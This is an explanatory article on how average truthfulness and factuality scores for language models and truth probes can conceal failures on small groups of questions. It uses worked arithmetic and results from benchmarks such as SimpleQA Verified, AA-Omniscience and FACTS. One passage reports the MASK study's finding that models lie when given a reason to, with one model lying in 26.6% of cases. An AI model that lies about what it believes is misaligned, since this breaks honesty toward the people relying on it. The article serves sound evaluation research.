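# Truthfulness Scores and Hidden Failure on Rare Question Types

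## How an average truthfulness score can hide a failing group of questions

A truthfulness score measures how reliably an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles true and false statements. Developers publish these scores for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers publish them for tools that try to detect truth or falsehood from a model's internal workings. Most scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so a model or tool can score high while failing nearly every question of one type, if that type makes up a small part of the test.

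### Scores for models

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which evaluators use to score how often a model states facts correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 1,000 short questions about facts such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim or the longitude of Lilongwe. A second language model compares each answer with the reference and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last grade covers abstention, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

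The headline score is the average over all questions, and it can be computed in more than one way from the same answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on it, with 68% of all questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct), at 4%.

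All of these measure accuracy in the broad sense of whether a statement matches the world. Honesty is whether a statement matches what the model itself represents as true, so a model can honestly repeat a misconception or lie about something it has right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately on 1,500 examples. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral words and took its consistent answer as its belief. They then compared that belief with what the model wrote about the same fact when it had a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but not more honest (−0.60). A good result on a factuality benchmark is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

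The honesty score in that study also hides how often models evade the question. It is one minus the share of lies, so evasive replies count the same as honest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and so scored 73.4%, but none of the leading models in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

### Scores for probes

Each layer of a language model represents each word or word fragment in a sentence as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict a property of the text, here whether a statement is true or whether it is a lie. According to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language model activations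 in 2023 to predict whether statements were true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical design. They take the activations h at the full stop that ends a statement, subtract the average μ over the training statements, multiply each of the remaining numbers by a learned weight, and add up the results. A standard S-shaped function σ turns the sum into a probability:

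p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in their study, h and w each contain 4,096 numbers. One can picture w as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space. It is a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

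AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks statements, while accuracy also depends on the threshold, the probe score above which one accepts a statement as true. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 and an accuracy of 97.5% to 99.2% on a synthetic benchmark, and an accuracy of at least 80% on benchmarks of ordinary language. These figures measure how well the probes work, and the model itself may still get many facts wrong or tell lies.

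### The headline as a weighted average

Call any subset of the questions that share a stated property a group. (Other writers say subgroup, stratum, slice or subpopulation.) If the groups do not overlap and together cover the test, the headline accuracy A is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where w is a group's share of the test and a is the accuracy within that group. The shares add up to 1.

Sometimes the designer of a score chooses how much each group of questions counts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives four tests equal weight in its average, although the test of recall from memory has 2,104 questions and the one on images has about 1,500. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were nearly tied overall, at 62.1 and 61.8. But GPT-5 led by 77.7 to 63.9 on questions that call for a web search and trailed by 55.8 to 63.2 on recall from memory. Someone choosing a model for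 either task would learn almost nothing from the overall scores.

Small groups are harder to see than this. Take a test in which 97% of the claims are of familiar kinds and 3% concern obscure people. A model judges 96% of the familiar claims correctly and 40% of the obscure ones. Then

A = 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.9312 + 0.0120 = 0.9432

and the headline is 94.3%. Had the model done as well on obscure people as on everything else, the headline would have been 96%. A collapse on one group has cost 1.7 points, which on a test of 1,000 claims is only a little more than the margin of error from chance (about 1.4 points either way). Had the model got every claim about obscure people wrong, the headline would still have been 93.1%. A tally of the errors looks quite different: the 3% of claims about obscure people account for 32% of all the mistakes.

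### How badly a group can do

A reader who has only the headline can still work out the worst that it allows. Let one group have share w and accuracy a, and let b be the accuracy on everything else, so that A = wa + (1 − w)b. Solving for a gives

a = (A − (1 − w)b) / w

The larger b is, the smaller a must be, and b cannot exceed 1. Setting b = 1 therefore gives the smallest possible a, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − A)/w. Since an accuracy cannot be negative either, the lower bound is

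a ≥ max(0, 1 − (1 − A)/w)

The model answers a fraction 1 − A of the test questions incorrectly, and in the worst case all of these errors fall in one group. If that group makes up no more than 1 − A of the test, the model can get every question in it wrong.

| Group's share of the test | Lowest accuracy at a 90% headline | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
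| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

A system can average 95% and still score zero on a group that makes up one in twenty questions, even though many people would consider a system with that average dependable. On hard benchmarks, where scores are lower, the failing group can be much larger. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 68%, so judging by that score alone, the model could have failed every question in a group that makes up nearly a third of the benchmark. This is one reason Artificial Analysis also publishes results by domain.

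The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and code. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) limits how much such an agent's average performance on existing tasks may change. If the average change is at most δ, the change within a group that makes up a share w of the tasks is at most δ/w. This limit is useless when w is smaller than δ.

A probe's errors sometimes fall almost entirely on one type of statement, as in the worst case. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From the model's fourth layer onward, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. On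 a test with 95 plain statements for every five negated ones, such a probe would score about 95% accuracy, right at the bound, while getting almost every negated statement wrong. The failure disappears in the middle layers, but choosing a layer that avoids it requires checking the negated statements separately.

A second case involves number comparisons. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined truth probes published by Marks and Tegmark. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another had an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, in both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements had an accuracy of 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one.

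The bound is still pessimistic for most groups, because it allows a group to consist of only the questions the model gets wrong. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the evaluator define groups by chosen attributes, such as a patient's age and race or the length of a prompt. They estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes and average it over the worst-off share α of the population. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they set α at 5%, about the size of the smallest single-race group of patients aged 50 or over. They also run the calculation in reverse to find the smallest group size at which performance is still acceptable. If the evaluator knows only that the average score is 95% and requires an accuracy of 80%, that size is a quarter of the test.

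### Dilution, mismatch and distortion

The example of the obscure people shows dilution, in which a group's failure barely moves the average because the group is small. Dilution is worst when nobody has labelled the group, because then its score can't be checked separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this situation hidden stratification, meaning that a test set contains unlabelled groups on which performance differs sharply from the average. For example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays did much worse on patients who had no chest drain. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem with rare facts in tests of language models.

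A larger test still dilutes the group's failures in the average, because the group's share of the questions stays the same. It does help an evaluator who reports the group's score separately, because the sample then includes more questions from the group.

A model's accuracy in use can differ from its test score when the mix of questions is different. Suppose a genealogy service uses the model above, and 20% of the claims there concern obscure people. Its accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 84.8%, although the model has not changed.

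Real benchmarks have lopsided mixes of questions. Haas and colleagues, who drew their questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, found that 119 of its 4,326 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and that 32.8% of all its questions asked for a date. A model that is unusually bad at dates would look worse overall than it is. When they rebalanced the answer types and topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.0 to 54.0, which suggests that the skew had little effect on that model's score. But they also favoured harder questions when rebalancing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the skew.

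A benchmark can overrepresent either common or niche knowledge. Badhe and colleagues argue that general benchmarks heavily favour common knowledge and almost entirely leave out subjects like local history and indigenous botany. A group with no questions in the test has zero weight in the average, so the score doesn't measure performance on it. SimpleQA favours niche facts, so a low score on it doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable on everyday questions. Changing the mix of questions can also change the scores by itself. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

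Pooling groups of questions can distort measures that are not plain averages over questions, mainly AUROC. Pooling two groups adds comparisons between a true statement from one group and a false statement from the other, and these can outweigh the comparisons within groups. Suppose a probe cannot tell true from false at all, but gives every statement about geography a high score and every statement about medicine a low one, with some random noise. Of 100 geography statements, 90 are true, and of 100 medical statements, 10 are true. Within each subject, the AUROC is 0.5. Of the 10,000 true–false pairs in the pooled test, 8,100 match a true geography statement with a false medical one, and the probe ranks all of those correctly. The pooled AUROC is 0.90.

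A pooled AUROC can also understate how well a probe works within each subject. A probe might rank statements perfectly within medicine and within geography, but score every true medical statement below every false geography statement. If the two subjects are equally large and half the statements in each are true, a quarter of the pairs come out backwards and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The lower bound from the previous section doesn't help with either error, because it holds only for averages. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass, avoids both errors by comparing passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem, then averaging across problems. By this measure, a probe that had learned only which problems are easy would score 0.5.

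Scores that account for abstention have a milder distortion. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and T the number attempted, the score is 2C/(N + T). The score pooled over groups is still a weighted average of the group scores, but each group's weight increases with how often the model attempts its questions. If a model often abstains on questions about obscure people, those questions therefore count for less in its score.

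### When an average is the right number

An average is the right number for estimating totals. If a service handles 10,000 claims a day with the same mix of types as the test, a model with 94.3% accuracy will make about 570 errors a day, and the service needs that figure to decide how many people to hire to correct them. An average is also reasonable for tracking one system over time on an unchanged test, or for a first comparison between many systems. Cheng and colleagues publish a single score to make comparison easier, but advise readers to analyse its four parts separately for the fullest insight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weight of every component of its overall index, so readers with other priorities can recompute it, and warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

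A high enough average score guarantees a minimum accuracy even in small groups of questions. If a group makes up a share w of the questions, the average must be at least 1 − w(1 − f) to guarantee an accuracy of at least f in that group. Guaranteeing even 50% accuracy in a group that makes up 3% of the questions requires an average of 98.5%.

The reasoning so far assumes that one error does about as much harm as another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that this assumption fails systematically in medicine because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so the cases with the least weight in the average are often those where a mistake does the most harm.

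## Deciding which questions the score should represent

Whoever assembles the test sets each question type's share of the weighted average, and a different mix can change which of two models looks better. Suppose 80% of a test covers familiar facts, 15% specialist facts and 5% obscure people, while the model's future users will ask about these in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| | Familiar facts | Specialist facts | Obscure people | Score with the test's shares | Score with the users' shares |
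|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 80% | 40% | 90.0% | 79.5% |
| Model Y | 90% | 85% | 70% | 88.3% | 84.5% |

Recalculating a score with new shares is known as reweighting, and it needs no new answers from the model. For Model X and the users' shares,

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.795

Model X is 5 points better on familiar facts, 5 points worse on specialist facts and 30 points worse on obscure people. It therefore has the higher overall score only if the share of familiar facts is larger than the share of specialist facts plus six times the share of obscure people. On the test, the first figure is 80% and the second is 45%, so Model X scores higher. With the users' mix of questions, the figures are 50% and 150%, so it scores lower.

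Reweighting works only if the test includes labelled questions from every group and those questions are about as hard as the ones users ask. If the obscure people in the test are minor scientists but users ask about their great-grandparents, the test's 40% accuracy on obscure people is the wrong number to put into the formula, whatever its weight.

### SimpleQA and its revision

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when models had nearly mastered older tests of short factual questions. Human contributors wrote its questions, and their habits shaped the mix of topics and question types. The largest cluster that Haas and colleagues describe is the one about Colombian municipalities. They also found eight questions about the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and seven about *South Park* episodes. They suspect that such clusters often came from a single contributor with poor incentives.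 Many of the questions were about dates, and another 24.1% asked for a person's name.

For their revision, SimpleQA Verified, they recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step:

| Step | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
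| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types, then topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Fix or remove ambiguous and disputed non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

For this model, faulty reference answers and strict grading mattered more than the lopsided mix of questions. Fixing them raised the score by 4.4 points, while the five earlier steps lowered it by a total of 1.1. The original grading instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so 8,333 was marked wrong as the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The revised instructions accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

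When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Cleaning up the reference answers had made the test easier, so at the end they also removed 73 questions that all the leading models got right, to leave developers room to improve. Before that step, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 627 of 1,073 questions correctly. If those included all 73 removed questions, it was left with about 554 correct out of 1,000, or 55.4%, which accounts for the last drop in the table.

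The revision also changed how models compare. The average score across 13 models hardly changed, but o4-mini rose from 20.5 to 23.4 and overtook Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 23.1 to 18.7. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 also lost a statistically significant 3.5 and 4.0 points. The preference for hard questions may be part of the reason, since it favoured questions that GPT-4o and an older Claude model had got wrong.

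A SimpleQA Verified score measures how often a model recalls hard, short, checkable facts from memory, across a fairly even mix of topics and answer types. It poorly estimates how often users will get a wrong answer, because neither the difficulty nor the mix comes from real use. Models that can search the web score almost perfectly on it. The benchmark also lacks some facts for reasons unrelated to measurement. It excludes 809 questions because of publishers' restrictions on crawlers, and some niche facts appear on only a handful of websites.

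### AA-Omniscience

For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose six domains first and then generated questions for them. The domains were business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. These account for 44% of US wages, and people in them already use language models for work that depends on precise facts. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

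An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit models related to GPT-5. All the questions are in English and many sources are American or British, so a good score in law is weak evidence of knowledge of Brazilian law, for example.

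The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then counts the correct answers (c), partially correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a), which go into three formulas:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

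Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, 20 partially and 300 incorrectly, and abstains on 180. Its accuracy is 50%. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave incorrect answers to 300 of the 500 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

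The index equals 100 × (A − H(1 − A)), where A is the accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, so a model can become more accurate without raising its index if its hallucination rate also rises. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the formula gives both models an index of about 43.

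No model led every domain at the launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was seventh in that last domain but sixteenth overall.

These domain rankings are now a year old, and the overall leaders have changed since:

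| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Highest index or net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| September 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Late 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. That October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published as a sample. It warns against comparing scores across versions, so the rise from 44 to 54 does not measure progress. Artificial Analysis still charts net scores by domain, but it rescales them within each domain and shows them as colours from red to green. Readers can easily see which model leads a domain, but it is hard to judge by how much.

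Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 on version 1.1 and got 68% of the questions right, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half as much, which would give the two models almost the same score.

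### The FACTS score

The FACTS score of Cheng and colleagues combines tests of image questions, recall from memory, web search and grounding. The grounding test checks whether a long answer sticks to a document given to the model. Each test counts for a quarter of the score regardless of how many questions it has, so one image question affects the score about 1.4 times as much as one memory question.

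User interest influenced the choice of questions in the memory test, but they are not a random sample of what users ask. Cheng and colleagues started with topics that many users had shown interest in and took the least frequent of them. They then required each answer to be in Wikipedia and kept only questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS score in the 2025 results, 68.8, and led on memory and search. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on grounding, 74.2 to 69.0, and was about level with it on images. A law firm that uses a model only to search the web and summarise documents, in equal measure, could average just the search and grounding scores. Gemini 3 Pro would still rank first of the 15 models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking would rise from tenth to fourth. OpenAI's o3 would fall from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 36.2 on grounding.

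### Weighting by use, equally or by harm

Weighting by use counts each group of questions in proportion to how often people ask them. It is the right choice for predicting how many errors a service will make. The proportions can come from logs or a survey, but both can understate what people need, because people stop asking questions that a model keeps getting wrong. An average over users can also hide a group of users whom the model serves badly, much as an average over questions can hide a type of question it often gets wrong. If questions about obscure people make up 20% of all questions on a service, they may make up 90% of a genealogist's questions and almost none of anyone else's.

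Equal weighting needs no data on how the model is used, and it lets a small group affect the average as much as a large one. In the example at the start of this section, it gives Model X 71.7% and Model Y 81.7%. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides the questions into groups. Splitting familiar facts into history and geography, with the same accuracy in both, raises Model X to 77.5% and Model Y to 83.8%, because familiar facts now count twice.

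Weighting by harm multiplies each group's share by the harm an error in that group does, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose an error about an obscure person does ten times as much harm as any other error, perhaps because it could defame a living person. With the test's original shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, Model X then scores 74.5% and Model Y scores 82.6%.

Nobody can measure harm precisely enough to defend the number ten. Often nobody has to, because the evaluator can work out where the ranking flips. Let h be the harm of an error about an obscure person, relative to any other error. The expected harm per question is then

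Model X: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 × h = 0.07 + 0.03h

Model Y: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.30 × h = 0.1025 + 0.015h

The two are equal when h is about 2.2, so people who disagree about whether such errors are three or fifty times as harmful can still agree on Model Y.

Weighting question types by harm still requires a starting share for each type. For a deployed service, that should be the type's share of the questions users ask. Equal weighting is more of a fallback for when nobody knows how people will use the model, or for a benchmark meant to cover a field evenly.

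### Checking whether the weights matter

If a model were equally accurate in every group, the weights would make no difference. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY of how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark. They first cluster the questions, putting two together if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible answers. This gives between 2 and 20 clusters, which they treat as subdomains. For a cluster with share wᵢ and accuracy aᵢ, and with A as the average accuracy, they calculate

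Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − A) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

K is 1 for a cluster whose accuracy equals the average and shrinks towards 0 as the gap between the two grows. The scale b is larger when the clusters' accuracies are typically further apart. The last line is a normalised entropy, which is 1 if all the p values are equal and close to 0 if one cluster has nearly all of the total.

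Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, cutting between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with larger cuts where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but shifted on those with low HARMONY, such as the biomedical test PubMedQA, often by a statistically significant amount.

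Larger models were not reliably more even, since HARMONY fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in the Gemma and OLMo families. Two OLMo 2 models became more even over most of their training while their average accuracy changed only slightly, so a nearly flat average can hide improvement as well as failure.

HARMONY is less useful for finding a collapse in a small group. For the three groups in the opening example, the formula gives both models 0.37, although Model X gets 40% of the questions about obscure people right and Model Y gets 70%. The scale b adapts to each model's spread, which cancels most of the difference. Even a model with identical accuracy in all three groups would get only 0.56, because 80% of the questions belong to one group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing HARMONY next to accuracy and present it as a complement to results for each subdomain,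 which are still needed to find where a model fails.

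## Choosing groups by how rare, oddly worded or consequential the questions are

An evaluator can group test questions in thousands of ways, but most, such as by the first letter of the answer, would reveal nothing. A property is worth grouping by if there is evidence that models answer questions with that property differently, or if mistakes on those questions do unusual harm. Rarity is an obvious candidate, but researchers measure it in several ways, and which subjects count as rare depends on the measure.

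### Three ways to measure rarity

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) ranks facts by how many people visit the Wikipedia page that contains them. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) counts a subject's statements on Wikidata, a database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia. A person's birthplace, for example, is one statement. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer.

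Counting training documents comes closest to measuring what the model has seen. It is also the only one of these proxies that measures how rare a fact is, rather than how rare its subject is. Millions of people may read a footballer's Wikipedia page, but few documents mention which primary school he went to. However, developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so an outside evaluator has to count documents in a public substitute.

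Three invented subjects show how much the choice matters:

| Subject | Page views | Wikidata statements | Mentions in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor whose first series came out last month | Many | Few | Few |
| Village whose census figures a volunteer imported in bulk | Few | Many | Few |
| Minor theologian quoted in many digitised books | Few | Few | Many |

The village and the theologian are in the tail by page views, the actor and the theologian by Wikidata statements, and the actor and the village by training text. Page views also depend on the language edition, so a singer who is famous in Indonesia may look obscure if only visits to the English page count.

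The cutoff for rarity also matters. Calderon and colleagues compare the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth and leave out the middle. Giordano and Razniewski exclude subjects with fewer than 10 statements. Their least popular group, subjects with fewer than 20, contains 62% of those that remain, so it is closer to the typical Wikipedia article than to a rare one. Neither study covers the large majority of people, who have no Wikipedia page.

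### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

Several tests found that models did worse on less popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues' PopQA (2023) sorted short questions by their subjects' page views, and Sun and colleagues' Head-to-Tail (2024) divided subjects into a popular head, a middle and an obscure tail. Min and colleagues' FActScore (2023) split model-written biographies into single claims and checked each one. Researchers usually took this to mean that models had never stored the rare facts, because the facts appeared too seldom in training or the models were too small. The models in those tests are now several generations old.

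Calderon and colleagues found that recent models have stored most rare facts but often fail to produce them. They built their benchmark, WikiProfile, from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that link two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. Gemini then wrote questions about each fact, checked them with web searches, and discarded the fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

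Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact at all. One gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, for it to continue. The other replaces the last sentence of that text with a question.

Four more questions test recall without the surrounding text. There are two phrasings in the order of the article (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in the reverse order (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

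Each model answers every question eight times. If a grading model marks c answers correct and i incorrect, the question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as recalled only if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The formula excludes abstentions and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of the total.

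Calderon and colleagues graded more than 4 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models. The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But when they answered without thinking, meaning without first generating intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of all facts according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

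The older explanation fits small models better. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

For Gemini 3 Pro, popularity made little difference to encoding and a large difference to recall:

| | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
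| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

In the strongest models, the recall gap without thinking often exceeded 25 points. By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. None of the questions required several steps of reasoning, which supports this conclusion.

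However, the pass rules cause part of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and a 90% chance for a rare one, with or without the Wikipedia text, and that its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99.8% of popular facts and 99% of rare ones, but all four questions for only 85% and 66%. These rates are similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, although recall is no harder than encoding in this example. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the example exaggerates the effect. Even when only the questions in the article's order count, GPT-5 recalls just 82.9% of the facts it has encoded.

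The very high encoding rates also apply only to Wikipedia facts that a web search could confirm, so they are weak evidence about facts from parish registers or local newspapers.

An evaluator who groups questions by rarity should therefore record whether thinking was on, since turning it on removed about 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's popularity gap. More thinking may fix a recall failure, but a model that never stored the fact needs search or further training.

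### What models volunteer about obscure subjects

Short questions test only the facts that the evaluator thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski instead ask a model to list everything it knows about a subject as short statements. They compare the list with statements from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. Coverage is the share of the sources' statements that the model's list includes. (Giordano and Razniewski call coverage "recall", in a different sense from Calderon and colleagues.)

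In June 2026 they tested three models on 200 subjects from each of three popularity groups:

| Model and measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
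| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better on more popular subjects by both measures. Llama 4 Scout's results barely changed with popularity, but only because it listed so little about anyone. GPT-5.4 covered less about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but a slightly larger share of its claims about them was supported. Someone who measured only precision, as FActScore does, might conclude that GPT-5.4 is better on obscure subjects.

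Small differences between neighbouring groups may be chance, because each percentage is based on 500 statements and has a margin of error of about four points either way. The prompt also gave an expected count of 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which could have produced part of the pattern. A statement without support in the sources may still be true.

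Among ten kinds of subject, including events, places and plants, people had the lowest combined score for all three models. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for no more than 16 subjects of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training limits its answers about people. A low score on obscure people could therefore come from their rarity or from these limits. An evaluator can separate the two by also testing famous people and obscure places.

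Subjects that do not exist are a useful extreme case. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 subjects, such as the Valdora Strait, for which the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A test with only answerable questions would miss this failure.

### Wording and language

Rephrasing a clear question seems to matter little. Calderon and colleagues wrote one version of each question close to Wikipedia's wording and another in more natural language, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Both versions were clear, however, so this is no evidence about typos, dialect or negation. (Researchers who test probes often measure unfamiliar wording by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text.)

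GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in the multiple-choice versions, so an evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would miss the effect.

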